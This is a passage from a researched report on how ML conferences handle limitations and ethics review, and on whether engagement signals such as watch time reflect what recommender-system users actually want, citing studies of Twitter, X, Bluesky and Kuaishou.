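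ICML uses almost the same words about rewarding authors. Its review form has a similar question, which mentions "potential negative societal impact" and asks reviewers for constructive suggestions if the discussion falls short. ACL Rolling Review assures authors that it will instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and that a "no" in the checklist is not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review and NeurIPS also warn that authors may be worse off if reviewers discover a limitation the paper has not acknowledged.

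These assurances mean that authors should not be penalized for admitting a weakness, but reviewers can still penalize the weakness itself. The NeurIPS form gives "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject an otherwise solid paper, and ICML gives it as an example of a weakness that could hold a paper to a weak accept. Suppose the example paper says that its ranking was never tested on users. A reviewer should not lower the score for the admission, but may still lower it because the test is missing. Authors who understand this may be tempted to leave the limitation out and hope that the reviewer doesn't notice.

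Ethical considerations affect the overall score too. At both NeurIPS and ICML, a paper can earn a 5 or 6 out of 6 only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations. Incompletely addressed considerations are a listed reason for a 2, and unaddressed ones are a listed reason for a 1. Under the written criteria, a reviewer who notices that a paper omits a serious harm can therefore give it a low score without involving an ethics specialist.

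NeurIPS reviewers can also raise the subject when they judge quality. Authors assign their paper to one of five contribution types, including "Use-Inspired", which is for work designed around a real application. For these papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to check that the application meets an existing need of people outside the research community and that the methods and measurements suit it. If the example paper were submitted as Use-Inspired, a reviewer could ask whether predicting watch time more accurately meets a need of the viewers or only of the company that runs the app.

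### What happens to a flagged paper

An ethics review at NeurIPS begins with a flag. The review form lists these major concerns:

- improper research on human subjects
- data privacy, copyright and consent
- data quality and representativeness
- safety and security
- discrimination, bias and unfairness
- deception and harassment
- environmental impact
- human rights, including surveillance

NeurIPS reserves the ethics-review flag for problems that would justify rejection if an expert confirmed them. It also asks reviewers not to lower their score for a concern they flag. If the problem is already clear, they should report it to the area chair instead. One example is a paper that fails to discuss how others could put its method to harmful use. In such cases, the conference might ask the authors to revise the final version, or reject the paper and encourage them to submit it elsewhere.

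If the example paper left out the risk of overuse, ordinary reviewers would probably handle the omission. A reviewer who wanted a specialist's opinion would have to choose the nearest heading, perhaps safety. ICML has a broader category on its form, "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", and asks reviewers to explain the concern in detail and say what expertise the ethics reviewer should have. Flags for research misconduct, such as plagiarism, skip ethics review at ICML and go straight to the programme chairs.

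Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS read papers that someone has flagged and write comments for the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair. In 2024, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers. They had about 12 days for the main conference track, with a later period for emergency requests, and also took part in any discussion that followed.

The authors can then reply, as they do to their other reviews. They might, for example, correct a misunderstanding or promise to discuss the harm in the final version. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026) explains that the ethics reviewers stay anonymous during this exchange and that the conference does not publicly label the paper as flagged.

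The main reviewers and the area chair consider the ethics comments when making their decision. Ethics reviewers at ICML and NeurIPS cannot reject a paper themselves, but in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS can also investigate a breach of its Code after publication and withdraw the paper's published status.

ACL Rolling Review adds a screening step. Under its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers must justify each flag, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before assigning a full review. ACL Rolling Review warns that unnecessary flags add to the workload and can delay valuable research. For the 2025 ACL meeting, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a 48-hour target for this screening and called for two ethics reviewers per paper where possible, with their reviews due before the area chairs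 made their final decisions. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* advise conferences to allow at least two to three weeks for ethics review and to set a strict deadline for flags.

Outsiders can see only part of this process. NeurIPS publishes the ordinary reviews of accepted papers, but the authors decide whether to publish the ethics review, as Hyland and Moss note. From 2026, ICML publishes the original submission of every accepted paper alongside the final version, so anyone can check whether the authors replaced the stock statement after review.

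## What authors write and what ethics reviews change

When a conference requires authors to discuss limitations or effects on society, nearly all of them do, usually in about a paragraph. If a reviewer then raises an ethical concern, authors are more likely to change nothing, or only the paper's wording, than to change how they did the research. Most of the evidence comes from general machine-learning and natural-language-processing conferences, and none of the large studies looks at recommender papers separately.

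### The NeurIPS statements of 2020

NeurIPS required a separate impact statement only in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. Their median length was 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words.

Authors opted out in about 10 percent of papers (185), claiming that the subject of social impact did not apply to their work. Ashurst and colleagues treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide which were opt-outs. They found 74 of these ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs, so a different reading could put the rate anywhere from about 7 to 11 percent. The rate varied most by field of research. It was 25 percent in theory and 24 percent in optimization, but only 2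 percent in applications and 1 percent in work on the social aspects of machine learning.

The statements focused more on benefits than on harms. On average, each contained 4.6 synonyms for "positive" and 3.6 for "negative". A fifth had no synonym for "negative", and a tenth had none for "positive". Ashurst and colleagues call counting synonyms a crude measure, since an author who mentions a use in healthcare probably means it as a benefit without saying so.

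A closer reading of the statements supports the word counts. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) took 300 statements from the same conference in random order and sorted their contents into themes, stopping when further statements added little. Some authors described only benefits, and a few declared that their work had no negative effects. Others listed benefits at length and added a short caveat at the end. One team ended its statement on a reinforcement-learning method by conceding that armies could use it, as they could any such method. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements followed each pattern, so their study shows that some statements favored benefits but not how common this was.

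In a count of topics, efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30 percent of statements, and authors often presented it as a good thing without saying who would gain. Bias and fairness appeared in 24 percent, robustness and reliability in 21 percent, and privacy in 19 percent. Only 10 percent mentioned the environment, and about 6 percent mentioned jobs and working life.

None of the 11 types of impact on their list covers misreading what people want, changing what they want, or keeping them on a service longer than they would like. The closest are privacy and media. Under privacy, one team noted that others could use its method to target people by their activity. Media mostly meant faked images and misinformation. A few authors may have raised the missing effects, but not often enough for the topic to be listed. Still, anyone who used the 2020 statements as models would learn to write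 about privacy and bias, and could easily overlook how a video feed affects the people watching it.

Ashurst and colleagues point out that only 16 percent of respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had sought outside support with their statement, and that just under half had spent less than an hour on it. The opt-out rate was 7 percent for papers written entirely by industry authors and 11 percent for purely academic ones, though the industry figure is based on only eight opt-outs. The rate also does not measure how frank industry authors were about their employers' products.

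### Three answers to the current checklist

Authors' answers to the current NeurIPS checklist vary just as much. Three papers from 2026 show the range but not how common each answer is.

Greenstein and Hallak (2026), in *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step*, prove results about a general optimization method. They answer "N/A" to the question on broader impacts, explaining that the work is foundational theory with no direct path to deployment. This is a reasonable use of the exemption. They also offer to add a discussion "if required by venue policy", which suggests that they saw the question mainly as a formality.

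Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, answer "No" to the NeurIPS question about social impact. They propose a statistical test that researchers can safely recheck whenever new data arrive. Their introduction mentions one benefit, that such tests discourage people from repeating an experiment until the result looks significant. They say they did not address negative effects but give no reason, although NeurIPS asks for one.

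Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work at the chip company NVIDIA, present a method in *Jet-Long* that lets language models handle much longer texts than they saw in training. They answer "Yes", and their justification refers readers to an appendix on the benefits and harms of deployment. They say the appendix separates what they measured from benefits they only think possible, such as lower energy use. Preference-learning papers could usefully do the same. The example paper could make clear that the gain in predicting watch time was measured and that any gain in users' satisfaction is only hoped for.

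### Optional and compulsory statements in music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of those only reported approval from an ethics board, and two others did not discuss any ethical implications of their work. The remaining 29, or 22 percent of all the papers, contained a real discussion.

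NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, makes the statement compulsory. Its guidelines cover funding, conflicts of interest and participants' consent. Barnett and colleagues found 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI or machine learning, and 49 included the statement. But most authors wrote one paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines and added little.

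Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of these raised copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 real discussions at ISMIR. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of admitting the problem. This is plausible, particularly because several of the models were trained on huge collections of recordings, but the two groups of papers also differ in subject, date and venue. The researchers decided for themselves which statements counted as effective, and one of the three they recommend as examples comes from Barnett's earlier work.

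Most of the harms described in these statements fall on musicians, through copied songs, lost work or imitated voices. Listeners, who are the users of a music service, get much less attention.

### What 16,067 limitations sections contain

In September 2026, Thaeprasit and colleagues published the largest study of limitations sections. They analysed 16,067 sections from papers at two leading language-research conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2020 and 2025. A language model split each section into short passages and labelled each one by type, such as a shortage of data or a narrow scope. Some labels covered passages that were not limitations, such as plans for future work. The model could also generate new labels, which the researchers accepted or rejected, and the list grew from 25 to 50.

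To test the model, the researchers labelled 150 sections by hand. Roughly 83 percent of the model's labels matched theirs, and the model found about 81 percent of the labels they had agreed on. The human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.644 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the model as another annotator left the score almost unchanged. The results are therefore reliable enough to show broad trends, but less reliable for small differences between categories.

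Before the two conferences required a limitations section, fewer than 10 percent of papers had one. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference under the rule, 97.8 percent did, and by EMNLP 2025 the figure was 100 percent. Across all the conferences held under the rule, 95 accepted papers lacked the section. Fifty of those discussed their limitations elsewhere, and 45 did not discuss them.

Since the mandate, the median length of limitations sections has stayed between 138 and 150 words, about the same as the 2020 impact statements at NeurIPS. The average section contained 1.63 types of limitation at ACL in 2020 and 3.02 at EMNLP in 2025, so each type now gets fewer words.

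Limits of scope, where authors say they tested only certain models, languages or datasets, are now by far the most common type. Their prevalence rose from about 30 percent in 2020 to over 65 percent in 2025. The fastest-growing kind is the warning that findings may not hold for larger models. Over the same years, authors wrote less about weaknesses in their methods.

A limit of scope is usually the easiest to admit because it leaves the main result intact. The example paper could state that all its data came from one app, and a reader would still believe that the model predicts preferences on that app. Admitting that watch time may be a poor measure of preference would be more damaging, since that calls the central claim into question. A limitations section can therefore satisfy the rule and still leave out the weakness that matters most.

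Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what authors wrote immediately before and after a limitation. When the next passage was not another limitation, it was about future work 40.2 percent of the time. Future work is common in these sections, so they shuffled the passages within each paper at random and found that chance would give 32.8 percent. They call this modest tendency to follow a limitation with future work a "soft landing", since it may make the weakness sound less serious.

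Some authors describe future work without stating the limitation it would address. In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that stated no limitations, and in those the researchers checked by hand, the limitation appeared only as a plan. If the example paper's limitations section contained only the statement that "testing on other apps is a promising direction", a careful reader could work out that the tests covered only one app, but a hurried reader might miss this.

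Authors also report strong results just before a limitation more often than chance would predict. Such results made up 17.5 percent of the non-limitation passages in that position, against an expected 11.8 percent, and 23.3 percent when the limitation was that the method had performed poorly. Thaeprasit and colleagues cannot tell whether authors do this deliberately. More usefully, 8.2 percent of the non-limitation passages after a limitation described something the authors had already done about it, also slightly more than expected by chance.

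### Why the trends do not show what the mandate caused

Authors almost certainly added these sections because of the mandate. Use jumped from under 10 percent to nearly 98 percent at the first conference that required them, and there is no other obvious reason.

The change in the contents of limitations sections is much harder to explain. Limits of scope became more common than weaknesses of method at almost exactly the time of the mandate. Authors who had to report something may have chosen the least embarrassing option, but large language models were also spreading through the field in the same period. Many researchers could not afford to test the biggest models, so they had a new and legitimate reason to write that their findings might not apply to those models. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn readers about this themselves.

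The mandate also changed which authors were in the sample. By subtraction, fewer than 300 of the 16,067 sections date from before it. Authors who volunteered a limitations section probably had more to say about their methods than those required to write one. The average section could therefore have changed a great deal after the mandate, even if no individual author wrote differently. This may also explain why the median length at ACL fell from 171.5 words in 2022 to 138 in 2023.

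Some of the trends began before the rule. Discussion of weaknesses in method peaked in 2021, and between 2020 and 2022 authors were already writing more about which languages they had covered. To isolate the mandate's effect, researchers would need a comparison with a similar conference that did not adopt the rule at the same time. They would also have to search whole papers for limitations, since authors without a dedicated section may have discussed them in the conclusion.

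### Do reviewers penalise authors who disclose limitations?

The conferences promise that reviewers will not punish honesty about limitations, but many authors seem to doubt it. Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues (2025), in *BAGELS*, cite earlier research suggesting that authors play down limitations because they worry about their chances of publication and their careers. The paper does not test whether this worry is justified.

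They used a language model to extract limitations and found an average of 8 in each paper and 10 in its reviews. This gives some support to NeurIPS's argument that authors gain little by leaving out limitations, because reviewers look for weaknesses anyway. But a paper's reviews combine several people's complaints, and the averages do not show how many of the problems the authors had already disclosed or how much each one affected the score.

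The reassuring openings and softened endings may come from authors' nervousness, but they could equally be a habit of academic writing. To test whether disclosing a weakness lowers a paper's scores, an experiment could give reviewers two versions that differ only in that disclosure. Neither Al Azher's group nor Thaeprasit's ran such an experiment. Authors who hide a limitation to protect their score are therefore acting on a belief that these studies neither confirm nor rule out.

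### What authors do after an ethics flag

Earlier research on ethics review, including Liu and colleagues' analysis of the 2021 NeurIPS round, covered a single round of reviewing, so it could not show what authors did next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues followed papers from one submission to the next. They used ICLR because it publishes the reviews of both rejected and accepted papers.

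The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number of flagged submissions per year rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a large publication database for later versions of these papers, allowing for changes of title and co-authors. They read the 601 best matches and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

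For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and placed the new version in one of five categories. "Procedures" covers things like consent, oversight and access to data, and "methods" covers the data, models, tests and experimental design.

| What changed in relation to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
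| Mainly the text: claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows total 76 papers, or 17 percent. Their authors had, for example, removed details that identified people, obtained approval from an ethics board or added a safety test. Nishi and colleagues conclude that flags seldom change the direction of research.

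Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might easily miss it. They therefore want conferences to require authors to confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper.

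### How far to trust the 17 percent

The figure covers only projects that reappeared. Nishi and colleagues traced 24 percent of the rejected and withdrawn papers, and nobody knows what happened to the other 1,411. Authors may have abandoned some of them because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a review could have. If they dropped one in ten of the untraced papers for that reason, counting those as changes would raise the share from 17 to 37 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the effect of flags for this reason.

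They also left out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Their authors may have made changes for the final version, when the conference still had some power over them, as happened with conditionally accepted papers at NeurIPS in 2021.

Some flags were probably mistaken and required no change. Pairs of NeurIPS ethics reviewers saw no issue 35 percent of the time in 2021. If the same share of ICLR's 446 flags were mistaken, and all 76 changes answered justified concerns, about 26 percent of the justified flags would have led to a change. ICLR's error rate may be higher or lower, but the study did not independently assess whether each flag was right.

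How rewording is counted matters even more. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 usually asked only for more discussion. An author who wrote a good paragraph in response did everything the reviewer wanted, yet Nishi and colleagues would record the change as mainly rhetorical. If the 153 papers with mainly rhetorical changes are added to the 76, authors did something about the concern in just over half of the cases. The 17 percent measures how often the research itself changed, which is a much stricter test than whether authors responded.

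Other weaknesses could make the 17 percent too high. Authors revise rejected papers for many reasons, and some would have added a safety test or a new dataset even if their paper had not been flagged, but the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they do not report how often they agreed.

Only three of the 25 researchers invited took part in the interviews, too few to establish why authors acted as they did. One thought that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third described the main criticism as a matter of presentation, but had also recruited 5,000 people for another round of labelling, a substantial change to the data.

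Even with generous corrections, many authors did not change their research after a flag. This is easy to understand for preference-learning papers. Suppose a reviewer flagged the example paper because its ranking might encourage people to watch more than they want to. Adding a paragraph about overuse would take an afternoon, whereas changing the method would mean collecting evidence from users and perhaps training the model on something other than watch time.

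### A language model as checklist assistant

Checking papers before submission can help authors sooner. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested language models on the checklists of 15 papers already submitted to NeurIPS. The following year, the conference let authors try such a tool themselves. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 read each paper along with the authors' answers, then commented on one checklist question at a time, without the comments being shown to reviewers.

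Authors volunteered 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. The assistant told every author to improve at least 8 of the 15 answers, and more than half to improve 12 or more, which gave them little idea of what mattered most. On the question about NeurIPS's Code of Ethics, its scores varied as much between repeated readings of the same paper as between different papers.

Of the 63 authors who completed the surveys before and after using the tool, 70 percent found it useful and 70 percent planned to change something. The share who had expected useful suggestions was about 20 percentage points higher than the share who later reported getting them. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 about excessive strictness. The tool mistakenly treated one study as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability". Language models have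 improved a great deal since then, so such mistakes are weak evidence of how a similar tool would perform in 2026.

In the survey, 35 responses described specific changes that authors planned to make. Fourteen authors intended to write fuller justifications in the checklist and six to add details about experiments, data or computing, but no more than two mentioned improving the discussion of limitations. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, and in three of these they changed the answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "Yes". More than half of the justifications they rewrote at least doubled in length.

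Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused these revisions, because their study had no comparison group. They also found that authors could raise their scores by having a language model invent more convincing justifications. That matters little when only the author sees the result, but it would be a serious weakness if a conference used the scores to screen papers.

NeurIPS also announced the tool only eight days before abstracts were due, when most authors had presumably finished their main experiments. Five said they had no room left in the paper for its suggestions. An assistant used that close to the deadline can improve how authors describe their research but can do little to change it.

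### Review before the research begins

The main alternative is to review a project while its authors can still change its data, measurements or goals. University ethics boards already review some research in advance. However, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) explains that under US government rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many boards also decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects. The example paper uses an existing public log, so a board might never review it, and a board that did would not consider how the ranking could affect future viewers.

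Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is meant to fill that gap. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the researchers receive the money only after completing the process. Researchers can submit a rejected paper to another conference without fixing its problems, but they may be unable to start a project without funding.

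The timing of an ethics review could matter a lot for a preference-learning project. A panel that read the plan for the example paper could ask how the team knew that people preferred the videos they watched longer. The team could then budget for a survey of users or choose a dataset that included one. By the time a conference reviewer asks the same question, the authors have usually spent the money and fitted the model.

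Early review is limited because plans change and a panel cannot assess results that do not exist yet. Asking early is also not enough if nobody with the right expertise helps, as the British nanoscience pilot showed. Stanford's panel partly addresses that problem, but its power comes from a university's grants. Much recommender research takes place inside companies that fund it themselves, and they would need their own reviews. Bernstein and colleagues cite Microsoft Research, which set up an ethics programme in 2013 that takes a wider view than most university boards, but they describe such programmes as rare.

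Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could review projects early by requiring a short ethics submission before the full paper. This would also reach company researchers, but it would have to run on a far larger scale than a university funding programme, and authors would have to describe their projects months earlier, often before deciding where to send them. A conference could limit the requirement to projects that plan to collect data about people or build systems for them to use. To test whether early review would change more research than a flag does now, a conference could follow the projects through to publication and compare them with similar ones that had no early review.

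## Clicks and ratings as evidence of what users want

The example paper treats whichever video a user watched longer as the one they preferred. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, and one that a person reports a stated preference. Recommenders learn mostly from revealed preferences because users produce far more behavioural data than answers to questions. If users' behaviour doesn't reflect what they prefer, a model can get better at predicting that behaviour while serving them worse.

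### When a choice does not reveal a preference

Inferring what people want from their choices works only if they notice their options and pick the one they want more. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been right.

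Habit and inattention have similar effects online. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed feeds that put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers deliberately left out people whose behavior matched their stated preferences, so the study helps explain the gap but cannot show how common it is.

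Curiosity can also cause a model to infer the wrong preference. Someone may watch a video to the end to find out what happens, then wish they had skipped it. The example paper also measures preference by seconds watched, which favors longer videos. A user who loves a ten-second clip but gives up on a two-minute video after 30 seconds appears to prefer the longer video.

The log covers only videos that the app displayed. If a user found both videos in a pair dull, the example paper still marks one as chosen. The Bradley-Terry model cannot correct this, since its scores are only relative. A pair of videos that the user enjoyed and a pair that they merely tolerated can produce identical records. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a news app, Park (2026) adds that clicks depend on an item's position and on what surrounds it. In that app's logs, a click showed that someone had opened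 an article but not whether they had read it.

### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues turned the potato-chip problem into a mathematical model in which a user has impulsive preferences (system 1) and considered ones (system 2). They treat the considered preferences as what the user really wants.

A visit to the app has two phases. In the first, the user still benefits from the videos. After each video, they want to continue with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each video is worth *v* on average and takes time the user could have spent on something else worth *W*.

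In the second phase, the user has had enough but cannot always stop. With probability *p*, each video triggers an impulse to watch the next, which adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. These extra videos are worth nothing to the user and still cost *W* each. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". The expected length of a visit, *T*, and the user's expected net benefit, *S*, are therefore:

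$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the user foresees this and does not open the app, so both values are zero.

Suppose each video in the first phase is worth 2 and the user's time is worth 1 per video. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
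|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Very moreish content nearly doubles the length of visits but cuts the benefit to the user by nine-tenths, while content that stays interesting for longer doubles both. A platform that records only the length of visits would see almost the same improvement from either. If it kept making its content more moreish, visits would keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit.

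Either kind of change could have caused the rise in viewing time in the live test described earlier. The problem arises in the model even though the platform's goal is to help its users, because the platform cannot observe whether it has helped them.

In this model, if moreish videos are also more valuable to the user, visit length and user benefit can rise together up to a point. After that, the benefit falls while visits keep getting longer. A platform would need evidence besides behaviour during the visit to know whether it had passed that point.

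The model is greatly simplified and assumes that people can accurately estimate what a visit is worth to them, which many probably can't. Favouring the considered preferences is also a value judgement, since someone who planned to watch a lecture but spent a happy half hour on cat videos might not agree that the time was wasted. The model shows how engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but finding out how often this happens requires data from users.

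Users can try to correct the signal by resisting what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calculates how much restraint this takes. Suppose someone wants calm music while working, but lively music keeps them listening for ten tracks and calm music for only five. An algorithm that maximizes listening will keep choosing lively music unless the listener refuses it more than half the time.

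### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether stated and revealed preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and had them install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them during collection. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

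Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If it was political, they also rated its slant and its hostility towards the other side.

The table gives the average difference, in standard deviations, between the engagement-based tweets and the most recent ones. The standard deviation measures how much ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

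| What participants rated | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Strength of political slant | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Engagement was of some use as a guide, since participants slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked. But the gain in stated preference was very small, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the service. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the latest posts.

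Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the tweets in this feed expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility, and made readers happier.

The calmer feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Asking people what they want could therefore have the drawback of giving them more political content they already agree with. Whether that would change their opinions is a separate question.

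This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the simulated feed. The feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to include. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without adding more tweets from the reader's own side, so the trade-off may be avoidable. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also captured each feed at only one moment, so it offers little evidence of how people's answers would change after months with a different ranking.

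A later study of the same platform, by then called X, suggests that some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values correlated at 0.302 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.150 with those the algorithm promoted.

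The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, while the posts they replied to did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet under the weights Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The evidence on individual actions is limited because it comes from 149 participants. A person's values can also differ from what they want to watch, since someone can care deeply about nature and still open the app for football. Even so, the study is a good reason for authors to check each action separately instead of treating all "engagement" as the same signal.

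### Three feeds on Bluesky

In the audit of Twitter, people rated posts in a survey. A 2026 *Nature* paper led by William Brady of Northwestern University describes what happened when people used different feeds. According to the university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build custom feeds. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and surveyed them every week.

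One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", limited the influence of a few extreme users who post a great deal.

The engagement-based feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a lower post-election figure of 57.3 percent for political posts alone. The feed that limited extreme users showed people less outrage and fewer toxic posts than the engagement-based feed did. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more.

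The feeds did not produce significant differences in how much participants posted, liked or shared, so a company that judged the feeds by those actions would have missed the gain in enjoyment. These results are better evidence than a survey of single posts, because participants had used their feeds for weeks.

Why the third feed did better is less clear. Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely, while Kellogg Insight reports that it did not judge content and only made the loudest accounts less prominent. If the first description is right, some of the benefit may have come from filtering posts by content. Bluesky's users also lean left, and an election is an unusual time to measure how much people enjoy political posts.

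### Are surveys any better?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys. People's answers may not predict what they will do, or may reflect what they think researchers want to hear. Few people like to admit that they prefer gossip to accurate news. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by asking participants to design a feed for a fictional person, though people may also choose more high-minded content for someone else than they would for themselves.

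Some users may not have an answer ready when asked what they want from a feed. *Compass* (2026) argues that people often work this out only by reflecting on it over time, and that fast-paced video apps give them little chance to do so. Other users answer carelessly. Milli and colleagues asked participants about roughly 20 tweets per session and excluded those who failed attention checks, but acknowledge that tiredness may still have affected the answers.

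Surveys also produce very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5 percent of video views. Users answer fewer than 2 percent of those questions, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a log the size of KuaiRec, with 12.5 million showings, would contain fewer than 1,250 answers. The few people who respond may differ from everyone else, and the question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses most videos that people reject at once.

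Li and colleagues compared survey answers with behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual, and dissatisfied people engaged less. This suggests that the answers are not random, but it cannot show that surveys correct the errors in behavioural data, because the answers were checked against that same data.

Companies evidently still find survey answers useful. Eighteen experts at a 2024 workshop, summarized in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), saw unrealized potential in signals other than engagement, but listed the quantity and quality of data as barriers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes adding survey answers to a system that had relied on signals such as likes and watch time. Before this change, the system's recommendations had only 48.3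 percent alignment with users' true interests, according to a company figure that Social Media Today reported. In large A/B tests described in *Retentive Relevance* (2025), a ranking model built on survey answers increased engagement and the rate at which users returned.

These results counter the complaint that surveys fail to predict behaviour. They do not prove that users are better off, because people can return to an app out of habit. Still, clicks tend to be distorted by impulse, and surveys by embarrassment and low response rates, so comparing the two can reveal errors that neither would show alone.

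### Checking the training signal against a survey

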